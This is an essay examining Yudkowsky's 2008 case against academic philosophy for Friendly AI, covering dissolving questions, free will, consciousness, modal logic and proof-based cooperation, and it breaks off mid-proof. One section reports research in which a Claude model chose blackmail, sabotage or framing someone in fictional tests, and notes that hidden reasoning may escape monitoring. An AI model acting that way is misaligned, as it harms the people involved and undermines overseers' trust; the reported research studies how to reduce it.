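# Yudkowsky's case against academic philosophy as a route to Friendly AI

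## What Yudkowsky needed from philosophy to build a Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who in 2000 co-founded what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Over the following decade he worked mainly on what he called Friendly AI, a very capable AI designed so that its goals are, and stay, good for humanity. Between 2006 and 2009 he developed much of his thinking about it in a long series of linked essays called the Sequences. He first posted them on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and later moved them to LessWrong, a discussion site he founded.

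Several of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays dealt with topics that philosophers regard as theirs. "Dissolving the Question" (March) used free will as its example. In a group of April essays, he attacked the idea of philosophical zombies, imagined beings physically identical to people but without conscious experience. "Possibility and Could-ness" and "Grasping Slippery Things" (both June) examined what "could" amounts to inside a mind that is making a choice, and a run of essays on the nature of morality followed over the summer. Philosophers among his readers kept telling him to read the existing literature on these topics. On 27 August 2008, in "Against Modal Logics", he explained why he mostly didn't. He charged that decades of academic philosophy, including the good analytic kind, had produced almost nothing he could use. The logics in the title, which add operators for notions such as "necessarily"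 and "possibly", were his illustration of this much wider complaint.

Analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking universities, relies on explicit argument, precise definition and often formal logic. One of its standard tools is conceptual analysis, the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for a concept to apply. Philosophers test the proposed conditions against intuitions, which are judgements that seem true without argument. For example, if someone proposes that knowledge is justified true belief, a critic might describe a person who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. That person has a justified true belief about the time, but most people feel that it isn't knowledge, which counts against the definition.

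Yudkowsky wanted a cognitive algorithm, a step-by-step account of how a mind produces a given judgement or feeling, rather than a better definition of "knowledge" or "could". He also wanted the account to satisfy reductionism, by which he meant that it must explain a mental-sounding notion entirely through parts that are not themselves mental or mysterious. His model case was the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Pearl represents causes as arrows between variables and ties the arrows to facts about conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent if, once you know a third, learning one tells you nothing more about the other. A program can check such facts without first being given a concept of "because". Yudkowsky put the physicist Julian Barbour's attempt to explain time in terms of something timeless in the same class. One commenter objected that physicists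 dispute whether Barbour's reduction works, whereas nobody disputes that heat is molecular motion. The objection is fair, and it suggests that Yudkowsky's standard is hard to meet even for the people he cited as meeting it.

### The argument of "Against Modal Logics"

The essay is loosely organized, and partway through Yudkowsky apologizes for how it must sound to people who have spent their lives on philosophy. Together, the essay and his comments on it yield an argument with five premises.

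1. The designer of a Friendly AI has to settle certain philosophical questions, implement the answers, and then find out, "possibly fatally", whether they were right.
2. An answer is usable for this purpose only if it is a cognitive algorithm, since a programmer cannot implement a notion that is still a black box.
3. Academic philosophers do not settle questions. They compile positions and arguments.
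4. They do not require one another to explain things in non-mental terms before giving credit for a paper.
5. Some philosophers do produce the right kind of work, but nobody has gathered it in one place, and finding it costs a designer more than it returns.

The conclusion is that the designer should do the work personally instead of going to the literature for it.

A programmer might need to understand consciousness because an AI that predicts people by simulating them in great detail might create beings who can suffer, and then delete them. The programmer therefore needs some way to tell a model of a person from a person. Philosophers of mind, however, still debate whether zombies are possible. Yudkowsky thought the answer was plainly no and comparatively easy to reach. He complained that the field had no standard answer that he could look up and find correct, and he doubted that people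 who had not settled the easy questions would build long, correct chains of conclusions on top of them.

Yudkowsky's complaint is limited to philosophy's failure as a reference work. People can use a chemistry handbook without redoing the chemistry, but when a philosophical debate is still open, outsiders who can't already tell good arguments from bad ones have no verdict from the field to rely on. Some philosophers may still have the right answer, as many did about zombies on Yudkowsky's own view.

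Yudkowsky wrote that philosophy met his needs only by accident or through extraordinary competence, and he named people who had that competence. He cited *Good and Real*, by the AI researcher turned philosopher Gary Drescher, as proof that he was not claiming a unique gift. He also named Daniel Dennett, the philosopher of mind, and Derek Parfit, best known for his work on personal identity and ethics. When a commenter brought up the logician Saul Kripke, Yudkowsky replied that the major people in a field often deserve their reputations and that he had never said good philosophy was impossible, only that the field had failed to systematize it enough to make it worth reading. He often checked the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a large online reference work by specialists, for the standard arguments when he had to explain something to other people, but he said it was no help with the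 AI problems themselves.

Yudkowsky's list of exceptions rests on fairly little reading. He said that he hadn't read much Dennett, and that he had stopped in the first chapter of *Good and Real* because Drescher's thinking was so close to his own that he wanted to write his version down first. A commenter called Zubon cited Sturgeon's Law, that ninety percent of everything is rubbish, and asked how likely Yudkowsky thought it was that the good ten percent would not be worth the search. Zubon read the essay as a defense of rational ignorance, in which Yudkowsky was declining to read the literature rather than rejecting it after reading it. That is not irrational, since people have to guess the value of most books before opening them. But it makes the fifth premise, about the effort of searching the literature, an estimate from a small sample, and a philosopher who knows the literature well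 could reasonably think the estimate is wrong.

### The first replies

Robin Hanson replied that the standard response to such complaints is to ask the critic to do better, with a tradition that could continue itself and not just a single good result. Another commenter, J, made a similar demand more rudely, telling Yudkowsky to publish in a leading philosophy journal before expecting anyone to take him seriously.

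Yudkowsky told Hanson that the essay was for philosophers who had asked why he was ignoring their work on the foundations of ethics. His reply to them was that it was the wrong kind of work, even compared with the philosophy that an AI researcher does need. If some of them had done the right kind, that didn't help him as long as he had to read through everything else to find it. He added that a philosopher who has not studied cognitive science and AI has no idea what Yudkowsky is looking for and no standing to complain. He also said that if he were trying to found a tradition, the posts on Overcoming Bias would form a large part of it, but he would formalize them, publish them in journals and give a higher priority to writing up his own theory of rational decision.

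This only partly answers Hanson's challenge. It explains why someone with a deadline might skip the literature, but it does not show that Yudkowsky's own way of working would give other people answers they could look up and rely on, which is what he found missing in philosophy. In August 2008 the alternative tradition consisted mostly of one author's blog posts.

Tyrrell McAllister, another commenter, agreed that analytic philosophy did not supply what Yudkowsky needed but disagreed about why. McAllister wrote that philosophers know the black boxes need opening, but they cannot agree on what is inside, or even on what would count as having opened one. They do produce a common vocabulary for comparing the candidate answers, down to some level of detail, and McAllister considered this a significant achievement. McAllister suggested that perhaps the only way to win such an argument is to build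 a working AI, in which case Yudkowsky's level of disregard for the philosophers was about right.

If McAllister is right, the fourth premise needs rewriting. Yudkowsky describes a profession with lax standards, which stricter ones would fix, whereas McAllister describes people who want to apply a strict standard but have no shared test for whether someone has met it. Telling them to be reductionists won't help much, because several of them already believe they have given the reduction, and their colleagues don't accept it. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to reform philosophy but has no practical consequence for the AI's designer, which may be why Yudkowsky didn't pursue it.

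Another commenter challenged the first premise, hoping that Yudkowsky's design could cope if zombies did turn out to be possible, and that he was also trying to minimize the number of philosophical problems he had to be right about. This is good engineering advice, and Yudkowsky followed something like it a few months later. In "Nonperson Predicates" (December 2008), he proposed that an AI could avoid creating simulated people without anyone solving the problem of consciousness. It would need a test that never classified a real person as a nonperson, but the test could fail to clear any number of actual nonpersons. This approach requires a designer to settle much less philosophy than the first premise does.

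### Minds that nobody wrote down

In the Kripke exchange, Yudkowsky also said that he could not write an AI until he knew how a mind represents possibilities. The word "write" fits how he pictured the job at the time: he planned to build a mind by programming it, and someone with that plan does have to know what to program. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's AI company in New York in 2000 to urge caution on its staff, and also showed him Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was developing.

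The second premise was wrong as a claim about what it takes to build a capable AI. Companies have since built AI systems without anyone writing down an algorithm for "could". Engineers set up a very large set of numbers, let an automatic procedure adjust them until the model predicts text well, and then train it further on examples and rewards. The resulting models discuss what might happen, compare options and carry out long plans.

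Yudkowsky's later work accepts that a builder can get a mind without understanding it, and treats this as the source of the danger. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes the book's description of present systems as "grown, not crafted" and identifies this as one of the core sources of danger in its argument. The book's central warning covers any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". This keeps the old premise in an amended form, since on this view a builder still needs to understand a mind to make it *Friendly*.

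This is now partly an experimental question. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined a failure that the AI company Anthropic had found in its Claude models. In fictional scenarios where Claude Sonnet 4 could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime, it did so in 22% of runs on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining very similar opportunities lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values before declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

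They then tried training data much less like the test. In it, a human user faces the dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants the model to have. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the imitation tests, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. Most of the effect came from the quality of the reasoning. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehavior went back up to 19%.

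This result is awkward for the 2008 argument, whose second premise says that unreduced notions are useless to a designer. The researchers trained the model on ethical reasoning in ordinary prose, full of words like "integrity" and "legitimate" that no one had reduced to anything. By Yudkowsky's standard the material was all black boxes, yet training on it changed what the model did. Little of the credit belongs to philosophy journals, since Claude had generated the text from a company document.

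It is unclear how far the effect reaches. Kutasov and colleagues say that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and that their tests cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still take harmful action. Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which discusses the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside trained networks. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so reading their written reasoning may catch less. The team responds by looking at the internal processing directly. This revives the demand for a cognitive algorithm, but researchers now look for it in a system that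 has already been built.

The word "fatally" in the first premise remains untested. Anthropic's researchers could watch a model attempt blackmail in a fictional office, change the training data and try again because, by their own account, models are not yet capable enough for such a failure to be catastrophic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) finds most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with quite alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If he is right, a builder needs good evidence about behavior in a limited range of cases and can leave much of the mind unexplained.

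How much would have to stay unexplained is also in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates from preliminary audits of a recent language model, Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job and that only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls his estimate a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. Knowing what a neuron responds to is also far from knowing the procedure it takes part in. But if he is even roughly right, a researcher who wants to know how a mind represents "could" can look inside one, which neither Yudkowsky nor the philosophers were able to do in 2008.

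## How a question is dissolved into the algorithm behind it

Yudkowsky had no artificial mind to inspect in 2008, so he worked backward from the mistakes that human minds make. *Dissolving the Question* begins with the fact that people think they have free will and that something in their heads makes them think so, whether or not they are right. He gave his readers the homework of writing a "stack trace" of that process, a programmer's term for a list of the procedures a program is in the middle of running, showing which one called which. The method runs as follows, with some details added from *Righting a Wrong Question*, which he posted the same month.

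1. Swap the question for one about the belief. "Do I have free will?" may have no answer, if the idea of free will is incoherent. "Why do I think I have free will?" must have one, because the belief is a real event in a brain and has causes.
2. Ask what kind of mind would produce that belief, along with the arguments people have about it. Psychologists who study biases work like this, since errors often reveal more about how people judge than correct answers do.
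3. Break the process into pieces that are not themselves confusing, until every intuition in the dispute has a piece that generates it.
4. Check for leftovers. If the question still nags, or if you suspect that someone has fast-talked you, keep going.

Most philosophers who work on free will stop well before identifying the mental algorithm that produces the question. Some weigh the arguments and give an answer. More careful ones define "free will" precisely first. Others prove that the notion contradicts itself or has no observable consequences. Yudkowsky thinks such proofs are sometimes correct, but a person can accept one and feel just as confused as before.

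He also rejects explanations that give a reason for people's confusion without describing how it arises. Someone might suggest that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and so had more children. Yudkowsky calls this story bogus, but even if it were true, it would only explain why the belief exists, without describing a mechanism that anyone could analyze.

### The falling tree

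In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky discusses whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. He accepts the usual explanation that one side uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air and the other uses it to mean an experience in somebody's head. He then asks why two people who agree about both the vibrations and the experience would go on arguing.

Yudkowsky's example is a factory worker who sorts "bleggs" from "rubes". Bleggs are blue, egg-shaped and furred, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that don't glow and contain palladium. About 2% of the blue eggs contain palladium, so they belong in the rube bin, but they glow as reliably as the other blue eggs. For one of these eggs, the answer to "Is it a blegg?" is no if the worker is choosing a bin, and yes if the worker wants to know whether it will glow when the light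 is off.

*Neural Categories* compares two small networks that could predict the features a worker hasn't checked from the ones already seen. The first connects every feature to every other, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections for *n* features, or 10 for the five features here and 4,950 for a hundred. Signals bounce back and forth, so the network may count the same evidence twice or take a long time to settle. The second connects each feature only to a central unit that stands for the category. It needs *n* connections, and activation flows from the known features into the center and out to the unknown ones in a single pass. Yudkowsky admits that neither design is biologically realistic, but he guesses that the brain is closer to the second, because natural selection favors designs that are fast and use few resources.

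Now suppose the worker has checked everything about a blue egg with palladium in it. In the fully connected network nothing remains to compute, since every unit stands for something the worker has observed. In the hub network the central unit can still take different values, because no observation fixes it directly. The same thing happens in naive Bayes, a statistical method with this hub structure, which Yudkowsky recommends understanding:

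P(blegg | features) ∝ P(blegg) × P(blue | blegg) × P(egg-shaped | blegg) × P(palladium | blegg) × …

After scaling the result against the same product for rubes, the program has a probability that the object is a blegg. That probability was useful for predicting unseen features, and the program still has it now that every feature has been observed. Yudkowsky claims that a mind built this way experiences the central unit as one more unknown fact about the object, namely whether it is *really* a blegg. The word "sound" can raise a similar question. Vibrations and hearing nearly always occur together, so one category serves for both until somebody imagines a forest with no listeners. He says the same of Pluto, because people argued over whether it was a planet when astronomers already knew its orbit, shape and mass.

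The model explains how such arguments arise, and it sensibly predicts that people should argue over things that have some of a category's usual features but lack others, and seldom over ordinary ones. Its weak point is the last step, because it doesn't explain why some internal states feel like open questions while most feel like nothing. As Yudkowsky says himself, nobody wonders whether a particular neuron in their visual cortex should fire.

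### A planner with only one possible output

Yudkowsky answered his own homework problem on free will in "Possibility and Could-ness". He used one of the simplest kinds of AI program, a planner, which has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions that lead from one state to another. A planner that searches forward keeps a growing collection of states it has found a way to reach, and it has a plan once the collection includes the goal. In his example, someone who knows how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley knows a way to drive from San Jose to Berkeley.

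The car is in San Jose and the goal is Berkeley. The planner also has a road to Santa Cruz, so it has a choice to make.

- The program marks San Jose as reachable, because the car is already there.
- It supposes that it drives to Santa Cruz, and marks Santa Cruz as reachable.
- It supposes instead that it drives to San Francisco, and marks San Francisco as reachable.
- It looks for roads onward. Santa Cruz leads only back to San Jose, but San Francisco leads to Berkeley, so it marks Berkeley as reachable.
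- It traces the route back to the start and outputs "drive to San Francisco".

The program is deterministic. It will choose San Francisco every time on this map, and a programmer who has already traced the code knows that the car will never go to Santa Cruz. But unless somebody has already done the search for it, the program can only find the right action by considering several and working out where each one would lead. It therefore has to treat the trip to Santa Cruz as possible.

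Yudkowsky proposes that "I could go to Santa Cruz" is how the mark "reachable" feels to a mind that searches for a plan. Philosophers and logicians usually represent possibility with special operators, but he treats it as bookkeeping within the search. The mark doesn't depend on what the planner wants. "I could jump off that cliff" can be true of someone who will certainly never choose to jump, because their brain can still suppose the jump and predict the result.

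Determinism seems to threaten this because people also rule states out as impossible, and they hear "physics determines everything" as ruling out every action but one. *Thou Art Physics* adds that people picture "me" and "physics" as separate causes competing to decide the future, so they conclude that whatever physics settles is not up to them. They make this mistake because they can't see that a decision consists of atoms. They can see that fingers are part of a hand, so nobody asks which of the two picked up a cup.

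| The intuition | The part that produces it |
|---|---|
| I could do either. | The search marks several actions as reachable before it picks one. |
| I could do it if I wanted to. | Marking an action does not depend on preferring it. |
| Nothing is settled until I decide. | The program has no access to its output until it finishes. |
| If physics settles it, I never had a choice. | The mind reads "determined" as "impossible" for every action but one. |
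| My brain did it, not me. | The mind represents "me" and "physics" as rival causes. |

In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky also argued for "Requiredism", the view that choice, control and moral responsibility, sensibly defined, *require* at least some patches of determinism. He was therefore taking a side on whether free will and determinism are compatible, after dissolving that question. One commenter objected that people might be machines with some genuine randomness in them. The planner explanation is compatible with this, because it would account for the feeling of choice equally well in a brain with a little randomness.

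### What people say in experiments

These essays are sketches and cite little psychology, though philosophers had already produced some relevant evidence. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) observed that their colleagues argued constantly about which intuitions people have but said very little about the processes that produce them.

Their participants, undergraduates at the University of Utah, all read about two imaginary universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so when John decided to have French fries, he had to make that decision. In Universe B, the same is true of everything except human decisions, so Mary, who also chose fries, could have chosen something else. Over 90% of the students thought our universe was more like B.

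Nichols and Knobe then asked some of the students whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. They told others about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% said he was fully responsible. In case the long story had made people forget determinism, they also tried a one-sentence version. The figure fell to 50%, still well above the share who said yes to the abstract question.

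Bill's story is both more upsetting and more concrete than the abstract question, and either difference might have affected people's answers. To separate the two, Nichols and Knobe wrote two concrete cases, one about a man who rapes a stranger and one about a man who cheats on his taxes. When the cases were set in Universe A, a clear majority said that the rapist could be fully responsible, and most said that the tax cheat could not. When they were set in Universe B, most people said that both could be. Emotion therefore seems to affect people's judgments even when both cases are concrete.

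The planning account fits the 90% figure well. If people treat choices as open because their own planning has to, they should think that decisions escape determinism. But the students were judging John and Mary, so the account must also assume that people understand others through their own planning. In an earlier experiment by Nichols, children and adults were more likely to say that a pot of water had to boil than that a girl had to steal a candy bar, which also fits. The result may hold outside Utah too. Nichols (2011), in *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will*, reports that people in diverse cultures reject determinism, but adds that the reason remains unclear.

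The planner makes no useful predictions about judgments of responsibility, because it has no part that would separate a rapist from a tax cheat when determinism applies equally to both. Nichols and Knobe lean toward the view that people hold a theory on which determinism rules out responsibility, and that strong emotion stops them from applying it. They also allow that emotion may be part of how people normally judge responsibility, or that a fast unconscious system may handle concrete cases. These are rough sketches of mechanisms too, but Nichols and Knobe ran an experiment to help choose among them, while Yudkowsky did not test his. Their evidence is also limited, since each comparison between the rapist and the tax cheat involved only about 45 students.

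Eddy Nahmias, another philosopher who runs such experiments, argued in *Determinism vs. Reductionism* (2006) that most people don't find determinism itself threatening, but fear certain mechanistic or reductionistic descriptions of how people work. The picture of "me" and "physics" as rivals predicts this better than the planner does. But Knobe and Nichols later studied how hard people find it to blame someone whose mind is described in terms of cognitive science. According to *Moral Responsibility And The Self*, they concluded that the difficulty comes from stable features of how people understand the self, not from superficial confusion. If so, pointing out that people are part of physics may not make the feeling go away.

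### Feeling finished

That possibility matters because Yudkowsky's sign of success is itself a feeling. He compares dissolving a question to waking up, which is unmistakable when it happens, although people often don't know when they are dreaming. He says that people who have finished will know it, but concedes that others can wrongly believe they have finished. By his own account, then, the feeling doesn't prove that a question has been dissolved.

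Even that much is doubtful. Nichols and Knobe mention the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to people who have measured them. Yudkowsky could reply that nobody who has measured the lines still *wonders* which is longer. That seems right for visual illusions, but it is less clear for free will. When Nichols and Knobe told 19 people about the conflict between the abstract and concrete answers and asked them to choose, 10 decided that nobody in Universe A can be responsible and 9 still held Bill responsible.

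Two people can also settle on different algorithms for the same question and both feel they have dissolved it. In *The Active Self* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces free will intuitions to a model the brain builds of itself. This model contains an "Active Self" with a kind of "vitalistic force", and Byrnes argues that people sometimes mistake their own feelings for properties of things in the world. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, he writes that these intuitions have very little to do with real psychology or neuroscience. Yudkowsky, by contrast, treats "I could" as a fairly accurate report of a search the brain carries out. Each account may be partly right, but only evidence about brains and behavior can show to what extent.

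### When an explanation leaves the belief standing

Explaining a belief need not show that it is false. In *Righting a Wrong Question*, Yudkowsky traces his belief that he is wearing socks back through his visual cortex, his retina and the light that reached it to the socks themselves. Someone who sees a lake in the desert can trace that belief the same way and find a mirage. The method is supposed to work in both cases, without the person using it knowing beforehand which one applies. One commenter tried it on consciousness and got stuck. When asked why they thought they were experiencing something, they felt an overwhelming urge to reply that they were.

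The fullest treatment of this difficulty is by David Chalmers, the philosopher known for the "hard problem" of why brain processes come with any experience at all. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) discusses how to explain why people *think* there is a hard problem. Saying that consciousness is puzzling is a behavior, so he expects psychology and neuroscience to be able to explain it. This is Yudkowsky's swap of questions. Chalmers thinks the research is well worth doing, but he denies that it would dissolve the hard problem.

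He sets out the opposing argument in two premises. The first is that our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness. The second is that if such an explanation exists, those beliefs are unjustified. Critics of religion argue the same way when they explain belief in God without mentioning any gods.

Chalmers's best reply is that an explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness may not be "independent" of consciousness, even if it never mentions consciousness. A physicist could explain somebody's belief in a table entirely in terms of particles, without mentioning tables. This wouldn't discredit the belief, because the particles make up the table. Likewise, consciousness might be what carries out the brain processes that lead people to talk about it. Chalmers also holds that people are directly acquainted with their own experience, so their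 beliefs about it may not need support from a causal explanation.

He admits to some remaining discomfort. If the same processes could run without consciousness and produce the same talk about it, it looks like luck that the talk is true. Chalmers cites Yudkowsky's 2008 work as one source of this argument. It seriously challenges anyone who thinks that philosophical zombies are possible, since a zombie would insist just as sincerely that it was conscious. But the argument is about what would follow from an algorithm that nobody has yet found.

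Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what could justify remaining confident in consciousness once every intuition about it has been explained away, and concludes that nothing further would need explaining. White, in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, replies to Chalmers that every main position on the hard problem can explain in its own way why people report one, and that nobody can choose between these explanations without already assuming a position. White may be too pessimistic about experiments, which can surely rule out some mechanisms. But even if Chalmers and Frankish agreed on every detail of the mechanism, Chalmers would still feel that a question remained and Frankish would not. Yudkowsky's check for leftover questions would then give opposite results for the same explanation.

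The check also assumes that people share the intuition. *Explaining variation within the meta-problem* (Irvine, 2019) challenges the common assumption that intuitions about the hard problem are more or less universal. If these intuitions vary, a single stack trace of "the human mind" won't cover everyone.

### Whether "should" can go the same way

In *The Meaning of Right* (July 2008), Yudkowsky said he would dissolve the question of what "should" means. He began with a planner and an example in which a train is heading for a child on the tracks. Pressing a button pulls a string, which flips a switch, which stops the train. If the child should live, then someone should flip the switch, and so should pull the string, and so should press the button. "Should" spreads backward from outcomes to actions, "could" spreads forward from actions to outcomes, and the planner has a plan where the two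 meet.

This shows how "should" gets from one event to another but not where it starts. In a simple machine, a programmer supplies the goal. For people, Yudkowsky proposes that "right" refers to an enormous computation that covers whether everyone survived, whether they are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else, including the arguments that would change a person's mind. The computation stays fixed when desires change, so if a pill made you want to kill people, killing them still wouldn't be right.

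The classic objection is the philosopher G. E. Moore's open question. Whatever natural property someone equates with goodness, it seems to make sense to ask whether things with that property really are good. Yudkowsky replies that "right" and "that big function" are two names for one computation in the asker's head, so asking why the function is right is like asking why 4 = 4.

Yudkowsky concedes that how the brain labels things "right" is "not the same question" as what is right. That makes "should" harder to dissolve than the question of whether the falling tree made a sound. Once someone understands the hub network, they no longer need to ask about the sound, but they could understand how brains produce moral judgments and still have to decide what to do. Slaveholders' brains also labeled things "right", presumably by much the same process, and describing that process doesn't show where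 they went wrong.

To get further, Yudkowsky needs his theory of what the word refers to, and a large part of his case for that theory is that it preserves intuitions like the one about the pill. This argument is very close to conceptual analysis, the kind of work he said he could not use, though it may be a good example of it.

Yudkowsky's account of morality also gives a programmer little to implement. He says that nobody can write down the computation it refers to, and that the account cannot settle moral debates "unless you can build a Friendly AI". He hoped that an AI could work out what people would come to value if they knew more and had longer to think, but he left that for a separate essay. He expected the computations in different human heads to overlap considerably with each other, but not with those of a mind that only wanted paperclips.

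## Modal logic and decision theory as tests of the charge

Yudkowsky called the mistake he saw in modal logic "bouncing". Someone tries to explain what "could" means and ends up saying that the things that could happen are the *realizable* worlds A′ that follow from a starting world A under physical laws f. "Realizable" is no clearer than "possible", even though the definition looks mathematical, so the original notion is still unexplained and is now a basic symbol. Yudkowsky thought philosophers did this when they published new logics with "necessary" and "possible" among the basic terms. He wrote that he had to build an AI in the one actual world and couldn't order a possible transistor.

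Logicians do define these operators, so the charge depends on how much the definitions explain. In the standard semantics, the definitions are short and refer to a model, which consists of a set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be), a relation of "accessibility" between worlds, and a list of which basic sentences are true at which worlds.

- □p, "necessarily p", is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it.
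- ◇p, "possibly p", is true at a world if p is true at one or more worlds accessible from it.

Different accessibility relations give different logics. If every world is accessible from itself, then whatever is necessary is true. A logician who wants the box to mean "it ought to be that" drops this condition, because people don't always do what they ought.

The definitions don't specify which worlds exist or what makes one accessible from another. Suppose two philosophers disagree about whether zombies are possible. One builds a model with a zombie world accessible from ours, and the other leaves that world out. Both have applied the definitions correctly, but each model only reproduces its builder's assumption about zombies. When a commenter told Yudkowsky that Kripke had shown possible worlds to be simply "states of information", Yudkowsky asked for an agreed answer to whether there is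 a possible world with zombies. He was right to ask, because describing possible worlds that way doesn't settle the question.

Thomas Forster, an academic philosopher and logician, makes a similar complaint. In *The Modal Æther*, he calls possible-worlds semantics a "laboratory toy", a device that works only when experts handle it under controlled conditions. Logicians can put whatever they like into the worlds of a model, but they cannot stipulate what is really possible. Forster also argues that truth at every world cannot explain all necessary truths. Facts about the worlds themselves, such as which objects exist in which world, would have to hold at every world too. "p is true at world 1" would then need checking at world 2, that claim at world 3, and so on. The assumptions that would stop this regress lead to the odd result that every individual exists in every world.

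Forster had thought these views so heretical that nobody would publish them, and for about a dozen years he showed them only to friends and students. This partly supports Yudkowsky's suspicions about what the profession rewards, but Forster, a philosopher, had reached much the same criticism without needing to build an AI.

### Operators that have a mechanism

The philosopher John Burgess, in *Modal Logic in the Modal Sense of Modality*, compares modal logic with geometry. Geometry began as a description of physical space and now covers a vast range of structures, most of which nobody takes for physical space. Modal logic has broadened in the same way, and Burgess says that "vanishingly little" of it now concerns what could have been otherwise. The large number of modal logics is therefore poor evidence of bouncing, just as the large number of geometries is poor evidence that mathematicians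 have failed to explain space.

Some of these logics also have practical uses. In dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programs, a world is a state of the computer's memory, and the states accessible from it are those that running the program can produce. "[x := x + 1] x > 5" means that x will be greater than 5 after the program adds one to it, which is true exactly when x is greater than 4 beforehand. Temporal logic treats successive states of a machine as worlds. An engineer can use it to write "every request eventually gets a response" and have a program search a chip design for a counterexample.

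A LessWrong commenter who used dynamic logic to analyze programs pointed out that any statement in it translates mechanically into ordinary logic. If R is the accessibility relation, "□p at w" becomes

∀v (R(w, v) → p is true at v).

The commenter almost never translated, because the modal version was easier to think with. Dynamic logic is cleared of the charge because the programming language defines what R is. Being translatable can't be the reason, since the same translation works for metaphysical necessity, where there is no agreed way to find out what R is. The commenter's rule was that people may use any operator whose meaning they can define without using the operator. This is a better test than anything in Yudkowsky's essay, and much of modal logic passes it.

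Philosophers have also tried to define necessity in less mysterious terms. Burgess illustrates the puzzle with a child who arranges 29 blocks in various patterns and finds that they never form a rectangle of several equal rows. The child has learned that 29 is prime, and the puzzle is how anyone knows that it *had* to be. By the mid-twentieth century, philosophers such as A. J. Ayer and P. F. Strawson held that such knowledge comes from the rules of language, which don't allow us to describe any world as one where 5 divides 29. Kripke's 1970 lectures badly damaged this view. Kripke argued that Elizabeth II could not have been Harry Truman's daughter. But finding out that she wasn't takes documents or a DNA test, so knowing the rules of English is not enough.

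Yudkowsky wrote that modern philosophy doesn't even strive for reductions, but here philosophers had proposed one, held it for decades and then found a serious problem with it. He could object that Kripke's example relies on an intuition, and that the interesting question is why people hold someone's parents fixed when they imagine her life going differently. That would be a good question for a psychologist, but philosophers had still attempted a reduction.

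He was even harsher about deontic logic, in which the box means "it ought to be that" and the accessible worlds are those where everything is as it should be. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, a LessWrong writer, listed deontic logic among philosophy's useful contributions and suggested that it could constrain battlefield robots. Yudkowsky replied that it was "not useful for anything in real life / AI", and that any competent AI researcher would see this instantly.

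An example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who teaches modal logic, shows what Yudkowsky might have had in mind. Norman lives in a world where eating doughnuts is illegal and everybody approves of torturing animals for fun. He eats doughnuts while torturing his kittens. He breaks that world's laws but not ours, and our moral code but not that world's. A logician can write down either verdict by choosing whose standards pick out the ideal worlds, but the logic doesn't determine whose standards to choose. That choice is most of the problem for a designer of Friendly AI. But the logic can still be useful for a robot with a fixed rule book, because the rule book supplies the standards, so "not useful for anything" goes too far.

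### Cooperation by proof

In April 2013 Yudkowsky attended a MIRI workshop that led to a paper built on a modal logic. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky wrote with five others, studies a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the players are programs that meet once and can read each other's source code.

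Earlier researchers had written programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, since adding an irrelevant comment to one copy causes the other to defect. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either if the opponent is also simulating you, because neither program ever finishes.

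FairBot, a program by Barasz and colleagues, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and □p now means "Peano arithmetic proves p". Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself.

1. FairBot's code makes it cooperate exactly when a proof of cooperation exists, so p ↔ □p.
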